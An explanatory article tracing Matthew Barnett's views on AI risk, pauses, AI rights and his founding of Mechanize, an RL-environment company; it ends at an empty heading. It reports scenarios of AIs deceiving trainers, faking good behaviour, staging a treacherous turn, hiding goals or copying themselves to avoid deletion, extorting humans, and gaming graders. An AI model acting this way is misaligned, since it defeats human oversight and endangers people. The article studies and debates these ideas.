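# Matthew Barnett's break with the AI risk consensus, from Epoch to Mechanize

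## Barnett's views on AI risk and a pause up to the end of 2023

Matthew Barnett is an AI forecaster who in April 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Before that he worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing power and data go into AI systems and uses the trends to forecast progress. He had spent years publicly arguing with people who fear that AI will end humanity, and some of them saw the company as a betrayal. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than his critics thought. His writing up to the end of 2023 is the baseline for judging how much they changed.

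Most of the arguing took place on two online forums. The EA Forum is the main discussion board of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's members prioritize reducing risks from AI. LessWrong is an overlapping forum about reasoning and AI. It grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and perhaps the best-known advocate of the view that AI will kill everyone by default.

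The argument best known on both sites is roughly as follows. AI systems will come to outdo humans at planning, engineering and persuasion. Alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, is hard, and developers may end up with an unaligned AI, one that pursues other goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. An unaligned AI therefore has reason to behave well while it is weak and to seize power once it is strong enough, a scenario known as the treacherous turn. The result would be human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value, which these communities call an existential risk.

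Calling this view a consensus means only that it is widespread. Dissent also came from within the field. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces an interview with a researcher who thought AI safety was among the best things to work on, but that its founding arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers they had influenced.

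### Timelines and a lost bet

Barnett first became known on these sites as someone who thought advanced AI was a long way off. In April 2022 a LessWrong post put the chance above 30% that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities, and urged EA leaders to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Tamay Besiroglu would later found Mechanize with Barnett.)

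They listed seven milestones:

- a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects
- a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator
- correct solutions, at the first attempt, to more than 80% of the competition-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run that used more than 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices
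- a robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes at near-human speed
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of these milestones would be reached by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. On the 2030 bet, a counterparty risked $3,000 to win $1,000, and so needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would be reached. Commenters pointed out that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no obvious reason to accept, so the offer did not really contradict the post Barnett and Besiroglu were attacking. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and that anyone who thought AGI might be close should be much more confident of seeing them reached.

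Nathan Helm-Burger and Tomás B. took the other side. By December 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose, and in March 2023, while the bet was still formally open, he conceded and paid. Besiroglu conceded in December of that year. Barnett judged that the bet had been bad even for someone with medium or long timelines, because the benchmarks were easier than they looked, with random guessing alone scoring 25% on MMLU. Three years after the offer, models had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but the dishwashing robot and Tesla milestones remained unmet.

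In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), Barnett changed his median date for transformative AI to 2047, with 2035 as the most likely period. By transformative AI he meant the first year in which world output grows more than 30%, or an event of similar weight. Playing with ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier for language models than he had believed. He had also underestimated how fast companies might scale up their training budgets. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037, but his overall median was later because he allowed for unrelated catastrophes, a 15% chance that the whole picture was wrong, and delays from regulation. He now expected regulation to hold AI back by 3 to 10 years, down from his earlier estimate of about 20.

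So he plainly changed his mind about how fast AI would advance, which is a separate question from whether AI will turn on us. During the bet, he had already said that he did not believe in a fast takeoff, in which a modest system rewrites itself into a superintelligence, and he still disagreed on this point after the bet ended. He saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping an economy.

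### A doom scenario without a coup

In May 2023 Barnett described his "modal tale of AI doom", the way he thought things were most likely to go wrong. In this scenario, AI improves gradually at almost everything. People use it to automate labour, and within one to ten years the share of output that AI and robots produce rises from 10% to nearly 100%, while economic growth speeds up at least tenfold. Human labour loses most of its value, so humans retire, handing real power to AIs while keeping their titles. At first this works, because nearly all the AIs are content to serve, though their values don't exactly match human ones. Those values then drift because of environmental pressure and something like cultural evolution, until the AIs decide they would do better to stop listening to humans. Humans end up disempowered or dead, perhaps only years or decades after the first AGI.

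He called this "somewhat likely" and very bad, and said he was not sure what to do about it, because it happens even with near-perfect alignment and no deception. He put it below 50% mainly because people could ask AIs to foresee the problem and advise on it. He said this might fail because there might be no remedy, or only a superintelligence might find one, and too late. People might also ignore the advice or be unable to coordinate well enough to follow it.

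This already differs from the standard story, because no AI hides its aims until it can seize power. Later in 2023 Barnett put the chance of a sudden takeover that quickly kills everyone in the single digits, and gave a higher figure for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause. In the future he thought most likely overall, governments regulate AI before it becomes dangerous, companies spend billions of dollars on safety to pass audits, and training on good behaviour yields mostly friendly systems, because it is usually simpler for a system to be good than to lie. Competition still pushes every job, including management, onto AIs, which gives them effective control of the world. Humans live on capital or welfare, and most are richer than people were in 2023.

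Readers reasonably asked what happens next. The hopeful forecast and the doom scenario both include automation, retirement and the transfer of control, and differ only in whether the AIs' values later drift. One commenter thought slight misalignment would erase nearly all the future's value even in the hopeful version. In 2025 a critic contrasted the May scenario with what Barnett was saying by then, as a sign of how far he had moved.

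### What GPT-4 was evidence of

Barnett argued that alignment might be easier than people had feared, based largely on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He made this case most fully that October in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), where he told three MIRI figures, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, that they ought to update their views. The post drew more than 160 comments, many of them about what it was claiming.

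The claim depends on distinguishing three things. An AI might *understand* human values, meaning it can predict what people approve of. Somebody might *specify* those values, which for Barnett meant having an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome is. And an AI might *care* about the values, meaning it acts to fulfil them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought understanding would be the obstacle and had always thought caring would be hard. But he argued that MIRI had also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 had made it look fairly easy.

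For the history, Barnett cited MIRI's own parables. In one by Yudkowsky, a genie asked to get your mother out of a burning building hurls her out, because the wish left out most of what you wanted. In a 2017 talk, Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and said that its instructions had omitted other things Mickey cared about. In both stories, the servant faithfully carries out a faulty instruction. Barnett observed that GPT-4 usually does what the user meant and answers moral questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person. He thought that people could before long ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value.

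In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to put in and all of it had to go in the right place. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had expressly disclaimed in the post.

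Another commenter summarised the exchange in a way Barnett accepted. The summary said that if values are complex, an AI is unlikely to end up with the right ones by chance, but a programmer can now point to them with a short line of code that tells the system to call GPT and ask what is good. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system doing the thinking. Soares objected that if a superintelligence optimises for whatever a language model's picture of humans would endorse, small flaws in that picture could lead to very different outcomes.

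The exchange that gets closest to the real disagreement began when a reader asked why, if a model can find our values, it should be so much harder to make it adopt them. The pessimists replied that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. They argued that training will correct a system that reasons badly about people, because it will probably reason badly about chemistry too, but that a system with the wrong goals can still be superb at chemistry. An optimist answered that developers choose what training punishes, so if half the training examples test for good conduct, bad conduct will be penalized as much as factual errors. The pessimists responded that a model might acquire some unrelated goal and also believe that pleasing its trainers is the best way to reach it. It would then pass every one of those tests, and training would have nothing to correct.

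Good behaviour from GPT-4 cannot settle that last point, since both sides expect it. Barnett's claim about specification was well supported, and the parables do read the way he said. One LessWrong reviewer agreed that the community had changed its beliefs between about 2007 and 2023 and was reluctant to say so. The specification claim supports "alignment is easier" more than his critics allowed but less than the post suggested, because most of the danger in the standard argument comes from AI not caring about human values. A year later Barnett wrote that he stood by the content but had worded it carelessly. He restated the point more simply, saying that people around 2015 imagined AIs that would follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme, and that language models generally don't do this.

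### The case against an indefinite pause

In March 2023, about 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems. That September, the EA Forum ran a debate on the idea. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) argued against an indefinite pause and set aside brief ones, about which he was quite uncertain. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance of one at 10% to 50%.

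Barnett thought an AI pause would tend to become lasting law. Some moratoriums do lapse, like the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, but Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months and contributed to a complete phase-out. If restarting AI development requires proof of safety, and the main fear is an AI that hides its intentions, nobody may be able to supply the proof for decades. Meanwhile chips and methods keep improving, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability, which gives governments another reason to wait. People who want to protect jobs or the status quo could also take the policy over from those who had asked for a temporary pause.

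The next argument is that a pause would be hard to enforce. Governments cannot get rid of tax havens, though nearly all of them would like to, because any one country gains by defecting. The gain from defecting on AI would be far larger. The technology also gets cheaper. On one estimate of the brain's computing power, training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 operations, which then cost around $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban made hardware ten times more expensive, progress would cancel the increase in about a decade (a tenfold drop takes a little over three halvings). Algorithms improve even faster. In computer vision, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu had estimated that the computation needed for a given result halves roughly every nine months. If that rate held generally, the requirement would fall by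 a factor of around 10,000 in ten years. Algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing speech.

Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He would accept even a police state if catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence fell far short of showing this, partly because of GPT-4 and partly because he saw no strong reason to expect an AI's motives to carry over badly from training when its abilities carry over well.

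The last part of the case is what delay costs. AI could make people many times richer and speed up cures for disease and ageing. The usual EA reply comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that even a tiny gain in the chance of humanity settling the galaxies outweighs almost any delay. Barnett picked out four assumptions underneath it:

1. Twice the resources are worth twice as much. This follows from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever or whatever enjoys it.
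2. The people now alive could be replaced by others without moral loss.
3. Waiting does not alter how valuable the eventual civilisation will be.
4. Future welfare counts as much as present welfare.

He criticised the third most strongly. He argued that anyone who thinks human values are fragile enough for AI to ruin should worry that thousands of years of cultural change would ruin them too. He added that if we give real weight to people alive today, a surprisingly high existential risk may be worth accepting to get AI sooner, as a paper by the economist Chad Jones suggested. He ended with the possibility that a pause would go too far and a stable world regime would never allow AI to be built. He instead favoured compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

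Barnett's claims concern pauses of different lengths. The 10% to 50% figure applies to a delay of ten years or more. The police state would arise only after several decades, and the point about drifting values applies only over centuries. A fifteen-year pause would count as indefinite by Barnett's definition but avoid most of the harms he described, though people alive now would still miss the benefits.

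One commenter thought governments would drop a pause long before they accepted totalitarianism, so campaigning for a pause barely raises the risk. Barnett replied that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies and that the past century had produced several totalitarian great powers. This shows that such regimes are possible, but not whether a pause would create one. Another commenter expected any lasting ban to work through norms, treaties and monitoring of the chip supply chain. The same commenter pointed out that hardware gets cheaper because selling it is so profitable, so a ban that multiplied prices by ten would cut off the investment that Barnett's estimate of a ten-year recovery depends on. This objection seriously weakens his argument from hardware but doesn't affect his argument from algorithms.

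Others pointed to human cloning, which the world has avoided without a police state. Barnett granted that a long taboo on AI was possible but thought it improbable, since rich companies were already racing to build AGI, the payoff was greater and would come sooner than with cloning, a trained system could be copied, and few people felt disgust at GPT-4. Another participant in the debate complained that hardly anyone there was proposing the pause Barnett attacked. Barnett answered that he was taking people at their word, and that Yudkowsky had demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium.

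These disagreements rested on different estimates of the danger, and Barnett gave numbers after a commenter kept pressing him. He put the chance of human extinction within a century at about 65% if no AI cared about humans at all, and about 25% if a few AIs cared, or all of them cared slightly, in the way people care about preserving wildlife. The commenter's figure for the first case was lower. The two disagreed about how likely AIs were to care about humans and whether current training methods could make them care.

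### Society's default response

Barnett was also optimistic because he expected every relevant nation to regulate AI, monitor its training and use, and hold people liable for harm, even if longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, did nothing further. He expected public attention to grow with the technology until it exceeded the attention given to climate change. In November 2023 he devoted an essay, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, to the claim that society would regulate AI strongly without special advocacy. He agreed in the pause debate that making no concerted effort on safety would be disastrous, but he thought it unrealistic that humanity would hardly try, as it does in most stories of catastrophe.

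A critic replied that more effort of the wrong kind would not help. If rewarding good behaviour only teaches an AI to look good, spending a hundred times more on it would make the AI better at pretending. Barnett's "default" is also hard to separate from the advocates' work. He expected governments to restrain AI partly because many intellectuals who fear extinction influence policy, but a good number of them are the advocates whose extra efforts he thought unnecessary, and it is hard to observe what society would have done without them.

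The same belief, that the public would be cautious about AI, explains why Barnett could be relaxed about catastrophe and alarmed about a pause. People who expect the public to neglect AI risk will want to push for more caution, but he worried that the push would go too far. Signs of this worry appeared in December 2022, three weeks after he shortened his timelines, when he published *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a mild case against allying with opponents of new technology. By April 2024 he was listing, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, the views that made him more optimistic than most EAs and less willing to support heavy regulation.

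## The case for AI rights and faster AI, 2024 to early 2025

In a December 2023 EA Forum post about the difference between alignment and moral achievement, Barnett questioned whether an aligned AI would be good to have, which the arguments of that year had assumed. An aligned AI does what its users want, and he expected most users to want more consumption for themselves. The typical American household spends about 3% of its budget on charity and gifts, and most people eat meat even if they dislike the suffering behind it. He thought it at least somewhat likely that the capacity to suffer would make AIs more productive or cheaper to train, which would give their owners a reason to allow it. If so, solving alignment might do net harm.

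A commenter replied that very rich people run out of selfish wants, so moral projects would eventually get most of the resources. Barnett answered that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. Much of what he wrote next used the low standard set in this post, by which an AI with its own values would be a worthy heir if it did better than people as they are, rather than people at their best.

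### Five positions

In April 2024 Barnett summarised his disagreements with other effective altruists in a quick take, a short, informal post on the EA Forum. He said that he was mostly stating these views rather than defending them:

1. There will be no treacherous turn. No single AI will be strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise. Unaligned AIs will campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade, as genetically engineered humans cleverer than the rest of us presumably would.
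2. Alignment will probably be fairly easy. After dozens of hours of testing, he judged GPT-4 more ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of humans, even on strange thought experiments it had almost certainly never seen.
3. Society will regulate AI strongly by default, and probably too much. He found it hard to name one technology that was clearly underregulated.
4. Unaligned AIs have moral value comparable to that of humans.
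5. Longtermism is only partly right. He would not raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points to cure ageing, but in realistic cases he thought speeding AI up was probably much better than slowing it down.

Most of these positions were familiar from 2023. The fourth had played little part in Barnett's case against a pause, and it changes what counts as a disaster. In his doom scenario of May 2023, things go wrong when the AIs stop listening to humans. Someone who gives AIs and humans equal moral standing needs a further reason to call that outcome bad.

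Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued against the second and third positions. Barnett had argued that judging work is easier than doing it, so people can tell whether an AI slightly smarter than themselves is behaving badly and can train it accordingly. That AI would then help align a smarter one, and so on. Greenblatt replied that by this reasoning GPT-2 could supervise GPT-4 through a chain of models of intermediate size. Researchers had tried such step-by-step supervision, and by his account it helped on chess puzzles but not at all in training the model that scores ChatGPT's answers. He allowed that a chain might work if every model in it was aligned and could reason carefully about what better-informed humans would want, though he doubted even that. The experiment doesn't refute Barnett, whose chain starts from humans rather than GPT-2, but it does show that keeping the steps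 small doesn't guarantee that the chain will work.

Greenblatt gave synthetic biology, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and AI itself as examples of underregulated technology. He estimated a chance of about 3% that an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would appear that year, and thought the danger of a foreign power stealing it was enough to justify strict security rules. Barnett asked why biology needed more regulation. Even if Greenblatt is right about all three, society may still overregulate most technologies. But his exceptions could kill very large numbers of people, and AI belongs with them if it is dangerous at all.

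### Would a utilitarian delay AI?

Barnett had already asked, in a quick take of February 2024, why effective altruists had not explored the case for accelerating AI. He returned to the question in February 2025 with a post arguing that the standard case for delay rests on assumptions that are not utilitarian. The standard case combines Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk ahead of speed with the claim that slower AI development reduces that risk. The argument against it in the two posts comes to this:

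1. An asteroid could end civilisation for good. AIs that wiped out or displaced humanity would carry civilisation on.
2. Those AIs would probably be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake.
3. Impartial ethics cannot favour humans, or human values, merely for being human.
4. Delay costs living people their lives, because some will die of diseases and old age that advanced AI would have cured.

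If the first three premises hold, the astronomical number of future lives in Bostrom's argument no longer favours delay, because valuable lives will fill the galaxies whether or not humans are in charge. The choice is then a trade-off between two dangers to people alive now.

In the 2024 post, Barnett added that total utilitarianism favours very large populations and that AI would remove the limits on population growth, so the theory seemed to recommend acceleration outright. In 2025 he claimed less, granting that somebody could build a sound utilitarian case for delay and saying only that hardly anybody had. Between the two, Barnett (2024) compared three outlooks in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*: longtermist total utilitarianism, a wish to preserve the human species for its own sake, and concern for people who exist now or soon will. He thought only the wish to preserve the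 species clearly favoured a long delay, and he didn't share it.

Greenblatt replied to the February 2024 post that speed itself is worth almost nothing to a longtermist. He estimated that getting advanced AI a year sooner increases the available cosmic resources by about one part in 10 billion, so what matters is how acceleration changes the outcome. Barnett asked what alternative had a large and predictable effect on the distant future. If safety research only changes which values later agents hold, he thought, its influence might fade over time, as the influence of most actions does. Another commenter answered that the generation that builds the first AGI surely has more influence over the long run than the millionth generation after it. Greenblatt's figure rules out any longtermist case for speed as such, but it doesn't show that delay is better, which he said he wasn't really arguing.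 Barnett hoped to influence future population size, but that influence could fade just as easily. He called the long-term effects on both sides very speculative and relied on the short-term effects instead.

The option-value objection is harder to answer. Emre Kaplan, another commenter, argued that AI will very likely change the world irreversibly, and that people can still learn more before that happens. A 2% better chance of utopia rather than mediocrity would then matter far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett said this reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. He later added that if AI values turned out better than human ones, delay could entrench the worse set. But humans who stay in control can still hand over power later, and they may never get it back once they lose it. So if we are equally unsure about both futures, we have a reason to wait, provided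 we can learn something by waiting. The best reply is the fourth premise, that people die in the meantime.

Doubts about whether AIs are conscious bear on the second premise. Ben Millwood argued that we more or less know that humans are conscious and capable of good, and should find out whether the same is true of AIs before giving them power. Barnett pointed to factory farming, slavery and genocide, and asked why humans should get credit for their potential when AIs did not. He also had an unusual view of consciousness. In the comments on *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett, 2025), he called himself an eliminativist, meaning that he thinks there are functional traits such as self-awareness and reasoning, but no real boundary between sentient beings and the rest. He was also close to preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences rather than to produce pleasant experiences,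 so an AI with strong preferences could count morally even if it felt nothing. These views protect the second premise only for readers who share them. Someone who thinks that only felt experience matters still has reason to worry about a universe full of machines that feel nothing.

Someone replying to Barnett quoted EA Survey figures that indicate roughly how many effective altruists might agree with him. The survey asked whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings.

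| Respondents | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.2% | about 47% |
| Those who rate AI risk a top priority | 36.6% | 29.6% |
| The most engaged effective altruists | 32.7% | 33.6% |

The people most worried about AI were the most willing to say that digital minds matter enormously, which fits Barnett's complaint that most of them can't be motivated by doubts about AI consciousness. But respondents could hold that view and still think it matters a great deal which digital minds get built.

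Barnett thought the real motive was partiality towards humans. He asked his Twitter followers, mostly effective altruists, whether they would admit immigrants from another universe who were biological and about as intelligent as we are. In early results, respondents were much more willing to admit people like us than people who cared only about their families or only about making paperclips. Greenblatt answered that he would be almost as happy with aliens who had something like morality and altruism as with humans, and quite unhappy with humans who wanted nothing but paperclips. Barnett replied that expecting evolved beings to be unusually thoughtful, on such weak evidence, was itself a form of partiality. But Greenblatt was predicting how AIs would behave, and a perfectly impartial utilitarian could make the same prediction, which weakens the charge of speciesism considerably. A reader of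 *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* made a similar prediction about humans, noting that the richest people already give large fractions of their wealth to what they at least call altruism, and guessed that this would grow.

Some readers thought Barnett was condoning extinction, and one compared his position to a film villain's monologue. Barnett replied that it was more villainous to let everyone alive die for the sake of the species. He insisted throughout that human extinction would be terrible for those who died in it. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, called it an absolute disaster for eight billion people but not an "astronomical" one, because AIs could still settle the cosmos. He had earlier compared AIs replacing humans to each generation dying and being replaced by the next. A critic objected that our descendants inherit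 our genes and culture, and so most of our values, while AIs might inherit very little. Barnett's view doesn't condone extinction, but it counts only the eight billion deaths as a loss, not the absence of the human generations that would have followed.

### How much safety must a year buy?

That limit makes the trade-off easy to calculate. As an illustration, suppose that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and that advanced AI would save all of them as soon as it arrived. A one-year pause then costs 60 million lives. To break even it must save as many in expectation, so it has to cut the chance of everyone dying by

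60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

The exact figure is lower when the risk is high, because an AI that kills everyone would not have saved those 60 million people. If the risk without a pause is 50%, the pause has to cut it by only about 0.38 percentage points.

Counting years of life changes the answer again. Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose they would otherwise have lived 10 more years on average, and that the average living person has 40 left. The pause then loses 600 million life-years, against 320 billion in an extinction, so it breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by about 0.19 percentage points. If AI also ends ageing, an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old could both gain centuries, and the figure returns to 0.75. The case for speed is therefore about four times as strong if AI abolishes old age as it is if AI only cures what kills people this year.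 Counting unborn generations as lost would bring the figure close to zero, but the first three premises were meant to rule that out.

Barnett made a similar calculation in February 2025. He supposed that a ten-year pause would cut existential risk from 2% to 1%, and estimated that it would lead to the deaths of 680 million people, or 8.3% of humanity. He calculated that even a two-year pause with the same benefit would not be worthwhile. His opponent agreed that a pause is not worthwhile if it reduces risk by less than about one percentage point for each year it lasts and future lives count for nothing, but expected a notably larger reduction. The opponent, who was in his mid-twenties, also had little to fear from old age. Barnett replied that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45, which was roughly Barnett's estimate of the chance that AI would kill him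 within 20 years.

By 2026 Barnett was saying that a year's delay would be clearly worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but that a decade's delay to cut it by one point would not. Both judgments are consistent with the illustration, so the disagreement is mostly about how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Barnett thought it would help very little, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia had all become safer through wide use rather than through waiting.

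Bostrom, whose argument had supplied the case for delay, considered the interests of existing people in a 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He compared building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you. On many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe was worth accepting, though he often favoured developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A critic objected that counting only existing people settles the answer in advance, which is also true of the illustration above.

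### Rights as a safety measure

The first of Barnett's five positions is that unaligned AIs will pursue their aims through the law, which they can do only if the law lets them. In August 2024 Barnett shared a paper on the EA Forum, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They modelled humans and unaligned AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They proposed letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, and an attacker would lose all the gains from future trade. A law against mistreating AIs would not have this effect, because it gives them nothing to trade with.

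In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expected AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any AI could take over the world. Because their owners could modify or delete them at any moment, these agents would have good reason to hide their goals or copy themselves somewhere safe. He imagined an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it tried to get them through theft or fraud, it could be deactivated and get no more, but if it could earn and own money, it could buy them. If AIs turned out to be aligned, granting them rights would do little harm, because they could hand their income to the people they served. He proposed combining rights with AI control, the attempt to stop unaligned AIs from getting around safety measures.

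Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that giving burglars our money would also stop them from sneaking around. Whatever the law allows, he argued, an AI that wants something the law forbids will look for a way to get it. Barnett answered that humans also want different things and mostly live in peace, and that people who study war blame failures of bargaining more than differences in values. He argued that only a few kinds of agent, such as one that values stealing for its own sake, would have a strong reason to break a well-designed set of rules.

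Byrnes then described an AI that would double its wealth if its human business partners died. It might secretly release a pandemic even with a 40% chance of getting caught, since AIs don't fall ill. It could offer not to in return for payment, but that would be extortion, and the terms would get worse for humans as AIs had less to fear from a fight. He thought human societies are stable because about 99% of people follow norms without weighing the alternatives, and that nobody should expect a population that always weighs them to behave the same way.

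Barnett thought AIs would learn norms by finding out what works, much as human cultures had. AIs would fear retaliation while humans remained powerful. Once humans were weak, they would no longer be in the way, and AIs would have as little reason to attack them as people today have to attack hunter-gatherers. AIs might also protect weaker agents because they expected newer models to surpass them one day. He thought humans could probably still secure a comfortable retirement even under extortion.

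The argument is strongest for the early period, when humans can still punish an attack and AIs have something to gain by waiting. For the later period, it depends on AIs being indifferent to us or adopting norms that protect us. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is not reassuring, because they lost most of their land to people who only wanted to farm it.

### Rights as something owed

Barnett also thought AIs might deserve freedom. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025), he argued that what a mind is made of should make no difference to its moral claims. We let children grow up, acquire power and use it in ways we dislike, so he saw no reason to deny an equally sophisticated AI the same freedom. He was willing to accept humans losing their dominance if it happened peacefully. He asked readers to imagine parents who "align" genetically engineered children by making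 them live as servants and rewriting any preference that gets in the way. He said most of us would find this horrifying, yet AI researchers treat doing much the same to AIs as a technical problem.

Philosophers had made similar arguments earlier. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, start from the principle that two beings can differ in moral standing only if some relevant difference explains it. They worry especially about human-grade AIs built to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Both arguments apply only to AIs that have moral status, and neither establishes that any particular system does.

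Barnett favoured extending freedoms to AI agents cautiously and step by step, because society has long experience of children and almost none of AI agents. This is much the same reasoning as the option-value argument, which had not persuaded him when people used it to support delay. He also granted that anyone who expects AIs with slightly different values to seize power violently can consistently insist on controlling them. He answered that whether they turn violent depends on the incentives we give them, so the moral case succeeds only if the safety case does too.

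Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, asked how these AIs would get money. He argued that employers would rather use obedient AIs than pay independent ones, and that because anyone can copy an AI, competition would push wages down to the cost of running it. Barnett had compared humans to aristocrats, whom industrial society overtook but did not ruin. But the workers and merchants of that time rose through their earnings, and Finnveden thought most AIs could not do the same. If he is right, the safety argument for AI rights is weaker too, because an AI that earns only its running costs has little to lose by breaking the peace.

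In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett addressed effective altruists who already cared about AIs but mainly wanted to protect them from harm. He thought this approach suited animals, which can't negotiate or sign contracts, but he expected advanced AIs to be more like adult humans, whose well-being depends above all on running their own lives. He described AIs' current legal status as functionally equivalent to slavery. One commenter replied that the most capable AIs will need the least help and that preventing torture matters far more than the right to start a business. Barnett agreed that weaker AIs matter too, but argued that ownership also protects against abuse, since an AI that owns its hardware or chooses its operator is harder to mistreat.

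Other commenters proposed not creating sentient AIs until somebody can be sure they won't suffer. This proposal is awkward for anyone who wants both AI rights and faster AI, because the more likely AIs are to be moral patients, the worse it would be to create huge numbers of them before the law protects them. Barnett responded to this timing problem by pressing for rights as soon as they become practically justified, and he didn't suggest slowing AI down until the law caught up.

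## The founding of Mechanize and the accusation of betrayal

In April 2025 Barnett, who had been arguing for faster AI, left Epoch AI with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize, a San Francisco company whose goal was "the full automation of the economy". The founders wrote that AI models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly, and went wrong when a plan had many steps. Mechanize would build the simulated workplaces, tests and training data needed to fix this. The founders estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, roughly the world's total wages, and promised abundance and much higher living standards.

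SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the investors include Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. TechCrunch covered the launch within days, under a headline about a controversial startup meant to replace all human workers everywhere. Besiroglu responded to worries about wages by saying that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare payments. That is little comfort to people who neither own assets nor live under a generous government.

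### From task to training reward

Mechanize makes RL environments rather than a coding assistant for the public. These environments are simulated tasks with automatic graders, used to train AI models by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Ifeng (凤凰网), describes sandboxes in which AI agents add features to software, deploy applications and debug code they have never seen. The system grades the result, and developers use the grades to train or test the model.

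Suppose the task is to add a password-reset feature to an online shop. Training on it might go like this:

1. The environment gives the model a copy of the shop's code, a command line and a written request of the sort a manager might send.
2. The model reads files, edits them and runs the program, perhaps over hundreds of steps. Nothing outside the sandbox changes.
3. When the model stops, the grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Does the reset link arrive, does it expire on time, and does the checkout still work? The attempt scores 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise.
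4. The model makes eight separate attempts, and two of them pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices made in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Then it moves on to another task.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Useful tasks are therefore ones that current models complete only some of the time, and the supplier has to keep making harder ones as models improve. The grader also has to be hard to fool. If it checks only that the page displays "email sent", the model may learn to display those words without sending an email.

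The same kind of task can train a model or measure it. In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, a benchmark that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance games console from scratch. A benchmark with an automatic grader becomes a training environment when its scores are used to train the model. Because Epoch was known for its benchmarks, some people suspected from the start that Mechanize would use Epoch's work.

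### The bet on ordinary jobs

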